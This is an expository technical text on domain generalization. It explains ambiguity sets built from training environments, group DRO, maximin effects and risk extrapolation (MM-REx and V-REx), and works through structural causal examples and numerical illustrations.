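# Convex-hull and extrapolated ambiguity sets built from training environments

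## Training environments, worst-case risk and interventions

Domain generalization is the problem of training a predictor on data from several sources so that it still works on a source absent from training. One common approach is to define a set of distributions that the test data might follow, called an ambiguity set (or uncertainty set, or perturbation set), and then look for the predictor whose worst performance over that set is as good as possible. The set can be built from the training sources. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) uses every mixture of them, and risk extrapolation (REx) goes beyond the mixtures by giving some sources a negative weight. Whether either method protects against the changes that actually happen depends on how the data are generated, which is a causal question.

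### Cows on grass, cows on a beach

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) gives the field's standard example. A commercial image tagger gave the label "cow" with confidence 0.99 to a cow in an alpine pasture. "Cow" was not among its top five labels for either of two pictures of cows by the sea. The labels for one picture included "mammal", while the other got only labels such as "water" and "beach".

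Beery and colleagues then measured the problem on pictures from motion-triggered wildlife cameras at 20 fixed locations in the American Southwest. A network trained at some of the locations misclassified 19.06% of held-out pictures from those locations and 41.04% of pictures from new ones. Cropping each picture to the animal cut both error rates by more than half, to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the rate at new locations was still more than twice as high. The mix of species was similar in the two groups of locations, so it probably does not explain the gap.

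Each camera location is an *environment*: one source of data with its own joint distribution $P_e(X,Y)$ of inputs $X$ (the picture) and outcome $Y$ (the species). The *risk* of a predictor $f$ in environment $e$ is its expected loss there,

$$R_e(f) = \mathbb{E}_{P_e}[\ell(f(X),Y)],$$

where $\ell$ scores a single prediction. With a loss of 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the percentages above are estimates of risks. Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimization, pools the data from all $m$ training environments and minimizes the average loss. The worst-case approach replaces the average with a maximum over an ambiguity set $\mathcal{P}$:

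$$\min_f \; \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \; \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(f(X),Y)].$$

*An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2021) describes this min-max objective as a single-round game in which the learner commits to $f$, and an adversary who has seen $f$ then picks the test distribution. It also criticizes the worst-case emphasis as often needlessly conservative, since nobody expects an opponent to choose real test environments. The game is a way to get a guarantee, and is most useful where a single failure would do serious harm.

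### Why the set is an assumption

The objective reduces to ordinary training if $\mathcal{P}$ contains only the training distribution. If $\mathcal{P}$ contains every distribution, the adversary can attach any label to any picture, so no predictor performs well. The useful choices lie in between, and picking one amounts to an assumption about which test environments might occur, as Krueger and colleagues (2020) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*.

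A standard choice of ambiguity set is a ball containing all distributions within some distance of the training distribution. Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026) explain in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* that the radius fixes the size of a shift but not how it arises. A ball large enough to include the shifts that matter may also include shifts that the process behind the data could never produce, and a smaller ball may leave out the ones that matter. For example, images of cows on a beach are far from images of cows on grass by most distances between distributions, even though the cows themselves have not changed.

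Data from several environments lets the modeller see which correlations change between them. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) imagine two countries in which 80% and 90% of cow pictures have a green pasture behind the cow. In the pooled pictures, the pasture is just a strong clue that the animal is a cow. Comparing the countries shows that the strength of this clue varies, while the shape of a cow does not. Arjovsky and colleagues criticise the usual practice of shuffling data before training because it discards this information. Splitting one data set at random does not recover it, because both halves follow the same distribution.

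Krueger and colleagues explicitly assume that the differences among training environments represent the kinds of difference to expect at test time, though the test-time differences may be larger. This assumption fails if, for example, the training environments are daytime pictures from different countries and the test pictures are taken at night. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015) state in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* that training data can be used to test whether a relationship holds across the training environments, but not whether it holds in the test environment. They doubt that anything nontrivial can be said about domain generalization without an untestable assumption of this sort.

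### Staying between two environments, or going past them

Suppose the two countries differ only in the share of cow pictures with grass in the background. Each environment is then a point on a line, one at 0.8 and the other at 0.9.

A *convex combination* is a weighted sum whose weights are non-negative and add up to 1. Weights of (0.3, 0.7) give 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.87, the value for a collection drawn 30% from the first country and 70% from the second. Every convex combination of 0.8 and 0.9 lies in the interval between them, which is the convex hull of the two points. For whole distributions, the convex hull is the *mixture set* that group DRO uses.

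An *affine combination* also has weights that add up to 1, but some of them may be negative. Weights of (−1, 2) give a share of −0.8 + 1.8 = 1.0, which is past the second country and means that every cow stands on grass. Weights of (2, −1) go past the other end, to 0.7. Reaching the beach, an environment with grass behind only 10% of its cows, takes weights of (8, −7). Weights of (−2, 3) give a share of 1.1, which no collection of pictures can have, because it would need a negative number of cows off the grass. Risk extrapolation therefore admits only weights of at least −α, for some bound $\alpha$. With α = 1, the interval widens to run from 0.7 to 1.0, which still excludes the beach.

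The same arithmetic works on risks. Risk is an expectation, so the risk under a weighted sum of distributions equals the weighted sum of the risks. For example, the crude rule "grass means cow" misses 20% of the cows in the first country and 10% in the second. At weights (8, −7), the sum is 8 × 0.2 − 7 × 0.1 = 0.9, which is the share of cows the rule would miss on the beach. This calculation requires no beach pictures, which is a large part of its appeal. But two environments span only one line, however many pixels a picture has, so no value of α can represent a change that is not along that line.

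### Structural causal models and interventions

A *structural causal model* is a set of equations, one per variable, each stating how that variable arises from its direct causes and a noise term of its own. Arjovsky and colleagues use this one:

$$X_1 \leftarrow N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + N(0,1).$$

Here $N(0,v)$ denotes independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance $v$. The variable $X_1$ causes $Y$, and $Y$ causes $X_2$. Both variables correlate with $Y$, so a regression will use either to predict it.

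An *intervention* replaces one or more of the equations, or changes their noise, and leaves the others unchanged. Fixing $X_2$ at 0 removes its dependence on $Y$ without affecting $Y$, whereas fixing $X_1$ at 5 changes $Y$ as well. Each intervention produces a new joint distribution of inputs and outcome, and so a new environment.

If the equation for $Y$ could change arbitrarily, prediction would be hopeless, so the usual convention is that interventions act on the inputs and leave that equation alone. Arjovsky and colleagues relax this convention slightly by letting the variance of the noise in $Y$ change within a finite range, because noise levels vary in real problems and the best prediction from the causes stays the same when they do. In their two training environments, the noise variance $\sigma^2$ is 10 and 20.

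For images, this is more of an analogy, because pixels do not cause one another in any interesting sense. Any causal structure is among the things the camera recorded.

### Causal, invariant and equal-risk predictors

The squared-error risks of three predictors follow from the equations. The last column adds an environment in which somebody fixes $X_2$ at one million.

| Prediction of $Y$ | Risk at $\sigma^2 = 10$ | Risk at $\sigma^2 = 20$ | Risk at $\sigma^2 = 10$ with $X_2 = 10^6$ |
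|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| $X_2$ | 1 | 1 | about $10^{12}$ |
| $0.09X_1 + 0.91X_2$ (least squares at $\sigma^2 = 10$) | 0.91 | 0.99 | about $8 \times 10^{11}$ |

The *causal predictor* is the predictor given by the structural equation for $Y$, which here is $X_1$. Its risk in the training environments is at least ten times that of either of the other two predictors, but it is the only one of the three whose risk remains acceptable in the last column.

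An *invariant predictor* is one whose relation to $Y$ is the same in every environment under consideration. For squared error, this means that the average of $Y$ given the predictor's inputs does not depend on the environment. $X_1$ meets this condition because the average of $Y$ given $X_1$ is always $X_1$. $X_2$ does not, because its best coefficient is 0.952 in the first training environment and 0.976 in the second, and it carries no information about $Y$ once someone has set its value.

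An *equal-risk predictor* has the same risk in every training environment, and $X_2$ is one. Its error is the noise in its own equation, which has variance 1 whatever $\sigma^2$ is. The causal predictor does not have equal risks here, since $Y$ is noisier in the second environment. So neither equal risk nor invariance implies the other. The causal predictor does have equal risks when the noise in $Y$ has the same distribution in every environment and the environments differ only through interventions on $X$, because its error is that noise.

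Invariant and causal predictors can also differ, since invariance depends on which environments are considered. If $\sigma^2$ stays at 10 in the equation for $Y$ and interventions affect only $X_1$, the third predictor in the table is also invariant, and its risk is 0.91, compared with 10 for the causal predictor. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that such non-causal relationships may exist and may predict better. Arjovsky and colleagues note that a regression on no inputs is also invariant in their example, but nearly useless.

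### When the causal predictor is the safest choice

The error of the causal predictor is the noise in $Y$, which interventions on $X$ cannot change. Any other linear predictor puts the wrong weight on some input, and an adversary who can shift that input without limit can make the error arbitrarily large. The causal predictor is therefore *minimax-optimal* over interventions of unlimited strength, meaning that no predictor has a smaller worst-case risk. *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* (2023) credits Haavelmo (1943) with the first formal statement that prediction from direct causes remains valid under interventions on variables other than $Y$. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2020) proves a version of the minimax result that allows for hidden variables. It shows that in linear models the causal function is the unique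 minimax solution once the interventions make $X$ vary without limit in every direction.

The argument fails when the intervention's size is limited. Set all three noise variances in the example to 1, and let the adversary only add to $X_2$ an independent random shift with mean 0 and variance at most $s^2$. The best worst-case predictor then puts weight $1/(2+s^2)$ on $X_2$ and the rest on $X_1$, for a worst-case risk of $(1+s^2)/(2+s^2)$. The causal predictor, which ignores $X_2$, has risk 1. This is needlessly cautious at $s^2 = 1$, where the best worst-case risk is about 0.67. At $s^2 = 98$ the difference is only 0.01.

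The saving depends on setting the limit correctly. Under shifts of variance 100, a predictor built for $s^2 = 1$ has a risk of about 11.7, while the causal predictor's risk is still 1. Christiansen and colleagues prove more generally that a minimax solution's worst-case risk is never higher than the causal function's if the test interventions belong to the set the solution was built for, but it can be higher if they do not.

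The mixture set and the extrapolated set both reweight the observed training environments, while the worst case over interventions allows changes to the equations, including some that may be identical in all of those environments. How much of that worst case does each set cover? And when does extrapolation return the invariant predictor, rather than one like $X_2$ that merely has equal risks?

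## Group DRO: protection against mixtures of the training environments

Each member of the mixture set is a weighted average $Q = \sum_e q_e P_e$ of the training distributions. The set is suitable when the test data mix the training sources in unknown proportions. For example, a hospital might expect patients from the same five districts as before without knowing how many will come from each. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) train neural networks against this set in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They call the environments groups, hence the name "group DRO".

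### The worst mixture is a single environment

The set contains infinitely many distributions, but finding the worst of them takes only $m$ numbers. The risk under a mixture is, as before, the same weighted average of the training risks:

$$R_Q(f) = \sum_e q_e R_e(f) \le \max_e R_e(f).$$

The inequality holds because an average cannot exceed its largest term. Putting all the weight on the worst environment turns it into an equality, so the worst risk over the mixture set equals the largest training risk. The possible weights form a simplex (a triangle when $m = 3$) with one training environment at each vertex, and a linear function on a simplex reaches its maximum at a vertex. The argument requires the risk to be linear in $Q$ but not in $f$, so it applies to deep networks as well as regressions.

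The rule "grass means cow", for example, misses 20% of cows in the first country and 13% at the earlier weights of (0.3, 0.7). It misses at most 20% in any blend of the two countries.

Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude from this that allowing mixtures puts no extra constraint on the learner, because an adversary who may choose any mixture will always choose a single training environment. A guarantee over the whole mixture set is therefore equivalent to a guarantee over the $m$ environments that define it.

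### Training by shifting weight towards high losses

To train a model with parameters $\theta$, Sagawa and colleagues write the problem as a game over parameters and weights, $\min_\theta \max_q \sum_e q_e R_e(\theta)$. One could find the worst environment at each step and train on that one alone. An earlier algorithm worked this way, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Their own algorithm moves the weights gradually:

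1. Start with some parameters $\theta$ and a weight $q_e$ for each environment, for instance $1/m$.
2. Pick an environment $e$ at random and draw a labelled example from it.
3. Multiply $q_e$ by $\exp(\eta_q \times \text{loss on the example})$, where $\eta_q$ is a step size.
4. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
5. Take a gradient step that lowers the loss on the example, with a step length proportional to $q_e$, and return to step 2.

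*Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (Konti, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same exponential rule but updates every weight at every step, which is easier to follow by hand. Suppose two environments have equal weights, losses of 0.2 and 1.0, and $\eta_q = 0.5$. One update changes the weights to 0.40 and 0.60. If the losses stayed the same, the harder environment's weight would reach 0.98 after ten updates. In practice its loss falls as its weight grows, and the weights settle once all environments with non-negligible weight have equal losses.

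If the loss is convex in the parameters, bounded, and has bounded gradients, the bound on the expected gap to the best achievable worst-case risk shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps. This guarantee applies to the parameters averaged over all steps. The theorem does not cover neural networks, whose loss is not convex in the parameters, but Sagawa and colleagues report that the algorithm still behaves well on them, with a run time within 5% of ordinary stochastic gradient descent. Thudi and Maddison (2024), in *MixMax*, are more critical of group DRO methods for such models. They describe them as computationally demanding and unstable, and note that training on equal shares of each environment sometimes gives a better worst case.

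The algorithm needs an environment label on every training example, though not at test time. It also needs the losses to differ between environments. A network that fits all its training data has almost no loss in any environment, so the environment weights barely change.

### What a weighted average of risks can reach

*Invariant Risk Minimization* contains the best-known argument against group DRO as a way to find invariant predictors. Arjovsky and colleagues consider a slightly more general objective, $\min_f \max_e\,[R_e(f) - r_e]$, where the constant $r_e$ is a baseline for environment $e$. Setting every baseline to zero gives group DRO. The same problem can take the form of minimizing a number $M$ subject to the constraints

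$$R_e(f) - r_e \le M \quad \text{for every training environment } e.$$

If the risks are differentiable and the constraints meet a technical regularity condition, the standard Karush–Kuhn–Tucker theorem on constrained optimization supplies a multiplier $\lambda_e \ge 0$ for each environment. At the solution $f^*$ these satisfy

$$\sum_e \lambda_e \nabla R_e(f^*) = 0, \qquad \sum_e \lambda_e = 1,$$

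and $\lambda_e$ is zero for any environment whose constraint is slack. In other words, the gradients of the worst environments cancel, so no small change to $f^*$ improves all of them at once. But $\sum_e \lambda_e R_e$ is just the risk under one particular mixture. A group DRO solution is therefore a stationary point (a point of zero gradient) of the ordinary training objective on some reweighting of the data.

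The earlier structural example, where $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$, shows how restrictive this can be. Its training environments have noise variances $\sigma^2$ of 10 and 20. For a linear predictor $aX_1 + bX_2$, the risk is

$$R_e = \sigma_e^2\,[(1-a-b)^2 + (1-b)^2] + b^2.$$

A weighted average of the two risks has the same form, with $\sigma_e^2$ replaced by an average variance $v$ between 10 and 20. Its minimizer gives $X_2$ a coefficient of $v/(v+1)$, which is between 0.909 and 0.952 for any such average. The causal predictor gives $X_2$ a coefficient of zero, so group DRO cannot return it here, whatever baselines are used. If negative weights are allowed, weights of 2 and −1 make $v$ zero and reduce the weighted sum to $b^2$. The causal predictor is then one of the minimizers, but this does not yet show that a worst-case method would choose those weights.

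Arjovsky and colleagues conclude that robust learning would never discover the invariance. This is true for this pair of environments, but the proposition does not prove it for every pair. For example, if $\sigma^2$ stays at 10 in both environments and the second replaces the equation for $X_2$ with $X_2 \leftarrow -Y + N(0,1)$, the two relations between $Y$ and $X_2$ cancel in an equal mixture. The best linear predictor for that mixture is then $X_1$ alone. Group DRO over linear predictors returns this causal predictor, which has a risk of 10 in both environments.

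So the proposition rules out any predictor that is stationary for no mixture. The invariant predictor is not ruled out if some mixture removes the unstable correlation, but mixing usually preserves the correlation when it has the same sign in every training environment.

How the data are divided therefore matters. Sagawa and colleagues built a data set called Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water. Only 56 of its 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. They made each combination of bird and background a separate group, so some mixtures of the groups have no correlation between bird and background, and others reverse it. Mixtures of the two countries with 80% and 90% of cows on grass allow only shares between those figures, whereas sorting the same pictures into "grass" and "no grass" would allow any share from 0 to 100%. But somebody has to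 know in advance that the background matters, and then label it.

A stationary point may not be a minimizer. Sagawa and colleagues prove that if the loss is convex and the set of parameters is convex and compact, a group DRO solution minimizes the risk under some mixture. They also give a non-convex counterexample with two data points and one parameter. The group DRO solution has a worst loss of 0.6, but every choice of weights leads to a minimizer with a loss of 1.0 on one of the points, so reweighting the data cannot reproduce the group DRO solution.

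Thudi and Maddison recover the convex result for flexible models by optimizing over functions instead of parameters. Squared error and cross-entropy are convex in the prediction, even when they are not convex in the model's parameters. The *Bayes error* of a mixture is the lowest risk that any predictor can achieve on it. Under boundedness conditions, the group DRO solution over all bounded functions is the best predictor for the mixture with the highest Bayes error. For squared error, this is the mixture in which $Y$ varies most once the inputs are known.

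This helps to explain when group DRO discards an unstable clue. A usable clue lowers the Bayes error, so the hardest mixture tends to be one where such clues are weak. This happened when the relation to $X_2$ changed sign. But with noise variances of 10 and 20, the hardest mixture is the noisier environment, although $X_2$ is an even better clue there.

### Test environments outside the mixture set

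With squared error and linear predictors, the guarantee also covers some test environments that are not mixtures, because the risk depends only on the second moments of the data (the averages of squares and products of the variables). In the structural example, setting $\sigma^2 = 15$ gives a Gaussian distribution that no mixture of the environments at 10 and 20 can reproduce. But its second moments match those of an equal mixture of the two, so every linear predictor has the same risk on both distributions.

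*Worst-case low-rank approximations* (Fries, Reichstein and colleagues, 2026) proves a result of this kind for principal component analysis, which summarizes many variables by a few directions. Its worst-case solutions are optimal over all environments whose covariance matrix lies in the convex hull of the training covariance matrices.

A different extension concerns regression functions. The regression function of environment $e$ is the average outcome at each input, $f^e(x) = \mathbb{E}_e[Y \mid X = x]$. Freni, Fries and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests*, consider test environments whose regression function is a convex combination of the training ones. Assume that the inputs have the same distribution everywhere and that the noise has the same variance $\sigma^2$. Then

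$$R_e(f) = \mathbb{E}[(f^e(X) - f(X))^2] + \sigma^2.$$

The square is convex, so replacing $f^e$ with a weighted average of the training regression functions gives a risk no higher than the same weighted average of the training risks. That average is at most the largest training risk, so the largest training risk bounds the risk in every such environment.

For example, suppose that $Y$ is $X$ plus noise in one environment and $-X$ plus noise in the other. In an equal mixture, the average outcome is zero at every input, but individual outcomes scatter around two lines. An environment where $Y$ is noise alone has the same regression function but less scatter, so it is not a mixture of the two environments. Every predictor has a lower risk there than on the equal mixture. Adding such environments to the ambiguity set does not increase the worst-case risk, because they are never harder than the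 matching mixtures.

The assumption about the inputs excludes many of the cases that matter for causal robustness. Interventions on $X$ usually change its distribution, and pictures of a beach contain different pixels from pictures of a pasture. The result is more useful when the distribution of the inputs stays the same but the outcome responds to them differently, as might happen after a change in prices or medical practice. *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations* (2024) takes a related step by extending a worst-case guarantee to unseen groups that the observed ones can approximate, and applies the method to data from hundreds of kidney transplant centres.

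### Maximin effects

Statisticians arrived at a close relative of group DRO from linear regression. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2014), in *Maximin effects in inhomogeneous large-scale data*, suppose that $Y = Xb + \text{noise}$, where the coefficient vector $b$ varies between environments and the inputs have a common matrix of second moments $\Sigma$. The explained variance of a predictor with coefficients $\beta$ is the amount by which it reduces the squared error relative to predicting zero,

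$$V(\beta; b) = 2\beta^\top \Sigma b - \beta^\top \Sigma \beta.$$

The *maximin effect* is the $\beta$ that maximizes the smallest explained variance over the possible values of $b$.

The maximin effect is the point closest to the origin in the convex hull of the coefficient vectors, with distance measured by $\Sigma$. For a known $b$, the best choice is $\beta = b$, which explains $b^\top \Sigma b$, so an adversary who moves first would choose the $b$ in the hull that minimizes this quantity. The outcome is the same if the adversary moves second, because $V$ is linear in $b$ and concave in $\beta$. If the hull contains the origin, the solution is zero, and no linear predictor can guarantee an improvement on predicting zero.

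In one of their examples, two independent inputs have coefficients $(1, \eta)$, with $\eta$ spread evenly from −4 to 6. Pooling the data gives coefficients of $(1, 1)$. When $\eta = -4$, the pooled coefficients give an expected squared error of 25, excluding noise, compared with 17 for predicting zero. The maximin effect is $(1, 0)$, which keeps the stable coefficient and sets the one that changes sign to zero. It explains the same variance, 1, at every value of $\eta$.

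This result comes from shrinkage towards zero, although it resembles the discovery of an invariant predictor. If $\eta$ ranged from 2 to 6, the maximin effect would be $(1, 2)$, which still relies on the unstable input. Group DRO also relies on unstable correlations when they keep the same sign across the training environments.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann also tried to forecast the next minute's change in the euro–dollar exchange rate from the previous five minutes of returns on twelve futures. Although least squares had over half a million training observations for only 60 coefficients, it did well early in the training period but poorly on later data. They divided the training period into three consecutive blocks and maximized the explained variance in the worst one. The resulting predictor performed more evenly over time and did about as well on test data as on training data.

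*Magging* (Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2014) turns the geometry into a computationally light procedure that fits each environment separately and then combines the fits. Freni and colleagues show that magging does not generally solve the worst-case problem when the distribution of inputs changes. The best predictor must then weight the environments differently at different inputs, which a fixed combination cannot do. In a simulation with such changes, their worst-case random forest had an average squared distance of 2.25 from the exact group DRO solution, compared with 4.48 for magging and 11.88 for a neural network trained by group DRO, even though the network had the same objective as the forest.

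### Raw error, explained variance or regret

Explained variance is one of three common quantities, each given by a choice of the baseline $r_e$. Raw error sets $r_e$ to zero, and explained variance sets it to the error of predicting zero. *Regret* sets it to the lowest error that any allowed predictor achieves in that environment, so it measures how much worse a shared predictor does than one built for that environment alone.

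With a single environment, the baseline is a constant, so all three give the same predictor. With several environments, the baseline determines which one counts as the worst. The table gives the best linear predictors for the structural example with noise variances of 10 and 20.

| Worst-case quantity | Baselines at $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $20$ | Weight on $X_2$ | Risk at $\sigma^2 = 10$ | Risk at $\sigma^2 = 20$ |
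|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw squared error | 0 and 0 | 0.952 | 0.930 | 0.952 |
| Explained variance | 20 and 40 | 0.909 | 0.909 | 0.992 |
| Regret | 0.909 and 0.952 | 0.934 | 0.916 | 0.959 |

Raw error gives the least-squares predictor for the noisier environment, because that environment always has the larger error. Explained variance gives the predictor for the quieter environment, where there is less variance to explain. Regret gives a predictor between these two, with an error in each environment 0.007 above that of the best predictor there. The raw-error predictor has a regret of 0.021 in the quieter environment. This is a small example of the point Agarwal and Zhang (2022) make in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, that ordinary distributionally robust optimization does not guarantee low regret everywhere. All three predictors still put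 more than 90% of their weight on $X_2$, as the stationarity result requires.

The differences can be much larger. *Distributionally Robust Learning for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023) describes how explained variance selects the point of the hull nearest the origin, while squared error and regret generally select others. In the example with coefficients $(1, \eta)$, if the noise variance is the same everywhere, minimizing the worst raw error or the worst regret gives $(1, 1)$, the centre of the range, with a largest error of 25 excluding noise. The maximin effect $(1, 0)$ has a largest error of 36 but never does worse than predicting zero.

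Fries and colleagues give a similar example for principal components. Three uncorrelated variables have variances of 0.9, 0.1 and 0 in one environment and 0, 0.4 and 0.6 in the other, and the task is to choose a single direction. Maximizing the worst-case explained variance gives a direction that explains 36% of the variance in both environments. Minimizing the worst-case regret gives one that explains 54% in the first and 24% in the second. Both figures are 36 percentage points below what the best direction for that environment would explain.

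The vertex argument holds for all three quantities. Explained variance remains linear in the weights because its baseline is itself an expectation. Regret is convex in the weights because it is a linear function minus the lowest achievable risk, which is concave as a minimum of linear functions. A convex function on a simplex also reaches its maximum at a corner. Freni and colleagues prove the regret case. They also show that the guarantee for hulls of regression functions no longer needs equal noise variances when the criterion is explained variance or regret, though for regret the allowed predictors must include the hull itself.

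Which criterion to use depends on what counts as a failure. If a large error does the same harm whatever its cause, raw error is the natural choice, even though one noisy source can determine the solution. Explained variance protects against doing worse than no model. Regret is fairer to environments of unequal difficulty, but it requires an estimate of the best achievable risk in each one.

### Too large in some directions, too small in others

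Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Stochastic Optimization*, object that the mixture set has no parameter to control its size, so its solutions can be overly conservative. They study decisions made without data from the target, such as how much of a new coffee product to stock when the only sales records are for similar products. The vertex argument explains the conservatism, because the set always includes the possibility that the target matches the worst source exactly, however unusual that source is. Adding another source can enlarge the set but never shrink it, so the worst-case risk of a given predictor cannot fall.

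Li and colleagues instead treat the observed distributions and the unseen one as random draws from a common population of distributions. They represent each distribution as a point in a space where a kernel function measures similarity, and fit a ball around the points, with one parameter controlling how conservative it is. Meinshausen and Bühlmann mention the simpler option of taking the worst case over a region that contains most of the possible coefficients. Another option is to restrict the mixture weights. For regret, however, *Distributionally Robust Learning for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* shows that the problem becomes NP-hard under general convex constraints.

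Konti and colleagues worry that the mixture set is too small. It is built as if each training distribution were known exactly and fixed, so it leaves out any drift within an environment. They put a small ball of nearby distributions around each training distribution and protect against all mixtures of distributions from these balls.

Both complaints can be true because the mixture set of $m$ environments has at most $m - 1$ dimensions, while the space of distributions usually has infinitely many. The set can extend far between two very different sources and not extend at all in other directions. Adding balls extends it slightly in every direction, but a distribution with a herd on the beach lies far outside it in one particular direction.

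## Risk extrapolation: allowing negative weights on training environments

Risk extrapolation gives some training environments a negative weight, so it can move towards the herd on the beach, which group DRO cannot reach. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* introduced two versions. Minimax risk extrapolation (MM-REx) is group DRO over a larger ambiguity set, while variance risk extrapolation (V-REx) replaces the worst case with a penalty on differences in risk between training environments.

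### The extrapolated set and its worst case

MM-REx minimizes the largest weighted sum of training risks, where the weights add up to 1 and none is below −α:

$$\min_f \; \max_{\lambda} \; \sum_{e=1}^{m} \lambda_e R_e(f) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_e \lambda_e = 1, \quad \lambda_e \ge -\alpha.$$

Every such choice of weights has the form $\lambda_e = (1+m\alpha)q_e - \alpha$, where the $q_e$ are ordinary mixture weights. Substituting this gives

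$$\sum_e \lambda_e R_e = (1+m\alpha)\sum_e q_e R_e - \alpha \sum_e R_e.$$

The last term does not depend on the $q_e$. The other is a multiple of the risk under a mixture, so it is largest when all the mixture weight is on the worst environment. Writing $\bar R$ for the plain average of the $m$ risks, the worst case is

$$\max_e R_e + m\alpha\left(\max_e R_e - \bar R\right).$$

This is the group DRO objective plus a penalty on the gap between the largest and average risks. It can be computed without searching over weights. If three environments have risks of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and α = 1, the value is 0.3 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.6. This corresponds to a weight of 3 on the worst environment and −1 on each of the others.

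Under the same substitution, subtracting $1/m$ from each weight gives $\lambda_e - 1/m = (1+m\alpha)(q_e - 1/m)$, so the extrapolated set has the same shape as the mixture set, enlarged by a factor of $1+m\alpha$ about the equal mixture. With two environments and $\alpha = 1$ the factor is 3, which is why the interval from 0.8 to 0.9 grew to run from 0.7 to 1.0.

A negative weight rewards a higher loss in environments where the predictor already does well. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that this is counter-intuitive, but they argue that a low risk in one environment may come from a clue that is unusually reliable there, so a predictor that stops using the clue will have a higher risk in that environment.

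### From the average to equal risks

Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020) point out in *Risk Variance Penalization* that the bound α places several methods on one scale. At α = −1/m every weight must be at least 1/m, so all the weights are equal and the objective is the average risk. At α = 0 the objective is that of group DRO. Positive values allow negative weights, which makes extrapolation possible.

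As α grows without limit, MM-REx enforces equal risks. The penalty factor $m(\max_e R_e - \bar R)$ is the sum of the gaps between the largest risk and each of the others, so it is at least the gap between the largest and the smallest. If that gap is $\varepsilon$, the objective is at least $\max_e R_e + \alpha\varepsilon$, which goes to infinity unless $\varepsilon$ is zero. The limiting problem is therefore to find the equal-risk predictor with the lowest risk. *Causal Invariance Learning via Efficient Nonconvex Optimization* (2024), which uses the same objective for linear regression under the name NegDRO, writes the limit as a constrained problem of this kind. An equal-risk predictor always exists in classification, because random guessing has the same risk in every environment, but may not exist in regression.

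If a predictor has the same risk $r$ in every training environment, then every affine combination of those risks is also $r$, however negative the weights, because the weights sum to 1. Krueger and colleagues describe this as flattening the "risk plane", the surface formed by plotting risk over the training distributions and their affine combinations. When the plane is flat, the predictor's risk stays the same at any distance from the training environments, as long as the change is in a direction they span.

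But the limit enforces only equal risk. In the structural example with noise variances of 10 and 20, the causal predictor $X_1$ has an MM-REx objective of 20 + 10α. The objective for $X_2$, an effect of $Y$, is 1 at every α, so increasing α only widens the advantage of $X_2$ over $X_1$.

Equal risk across groups of people is also one definition of fairness, and Krueger and colleagues note that with two groups, an existing fairness penalty has the same form as MM-REx. In fairness, equal risk is the goal itself, whereas in domain generalization it is useful only if it helps in unseen environments.

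### Penalizing the variance instead

V-REx adds a multiple of the variance of the training risks to their sum:

$$\sum_e R_e(f) + \beta \, \mathrm{Var}(R_1,\dots,R_m), \qquad \mathrm{Var} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_e (R_e - \bar R)^2.$$

Setting β to zero gives ordinary training with equally weighted environments, and letting β go to infinity again forces the risks to be equal. The penalty is half the average squared difference over all $m^2$ ordered pairs of risks:

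$$\frac{1}{2m^2}\sum_i\sum_j (R_i - R_j)^2 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i R_i^2 - \bar R^2 = \mathrm{Var}(R_1,\dots,R_m).$$

This follows from expanding the square. The terms $R_i^2$ and $R_j^2$ each average to the mean of the squared risks, and the product $R_iR_j$ averages to $\bar R^2$. For risks of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the squared differences over the nine ordered pairs sum to 0.12. Their average is 0.0133, and half of that is the variance, 0.0067.

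With two environments, both methods penalize the difference between the two risks. MM-REx minimizes $\bar R + (\alpha + \tfrac12)|R_1 - R_2|$, while V-REx minimizes $2\bar R + \tfrac{\beta}{4}(R_1 - R_2)^2$. The slope of the squared penalty shrinks to zero as the risks approach each other, so V-REx usually leaves a small gap at any finite β. MM-REx can reach exact equality at a finite α because the slope of its absolute-value penalty stays constant until the gap closes.

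With more than two environments, the methods can also rank sets of risks differently. MM-REx uses only the largest risk and the average, whereas the variance depends on every risk. The four cases below all have an average risk of 0.2.

| Training risks | MM-REx objective at α = 1 | Variance of the risks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.0067 |
| 0.15, 0.15, 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.0050 |
| 0.00, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.0200 |
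| 0.10, 0.10, 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.0200 |

MM-REx assigns the same value to the first three cases at every α, although their variances differ by a factor of up to four. V-REx assigns the same value to the last two, one of which has an unusually easy environment and the other an unusually hard one. Only MM-REx penalizes the case with the hard environment more.

V-REx still amounts to training with affine weights. Differentiating its objective gives environment $e$ a weight of $1 + \frac{2\beta}{m}(R_e - \bar R)$, and dividing these weights by $m$ makes them sum to 1. With risks of 0.10 and 0.20 and β = 100, for example, the weights are −2 and 3. These weights change gradually with the risks, whereas the MM-REx weights jump whenever a different environment becomes the worst. This is one reason Krueger and colleagues expect V-REx to be the more practical method.

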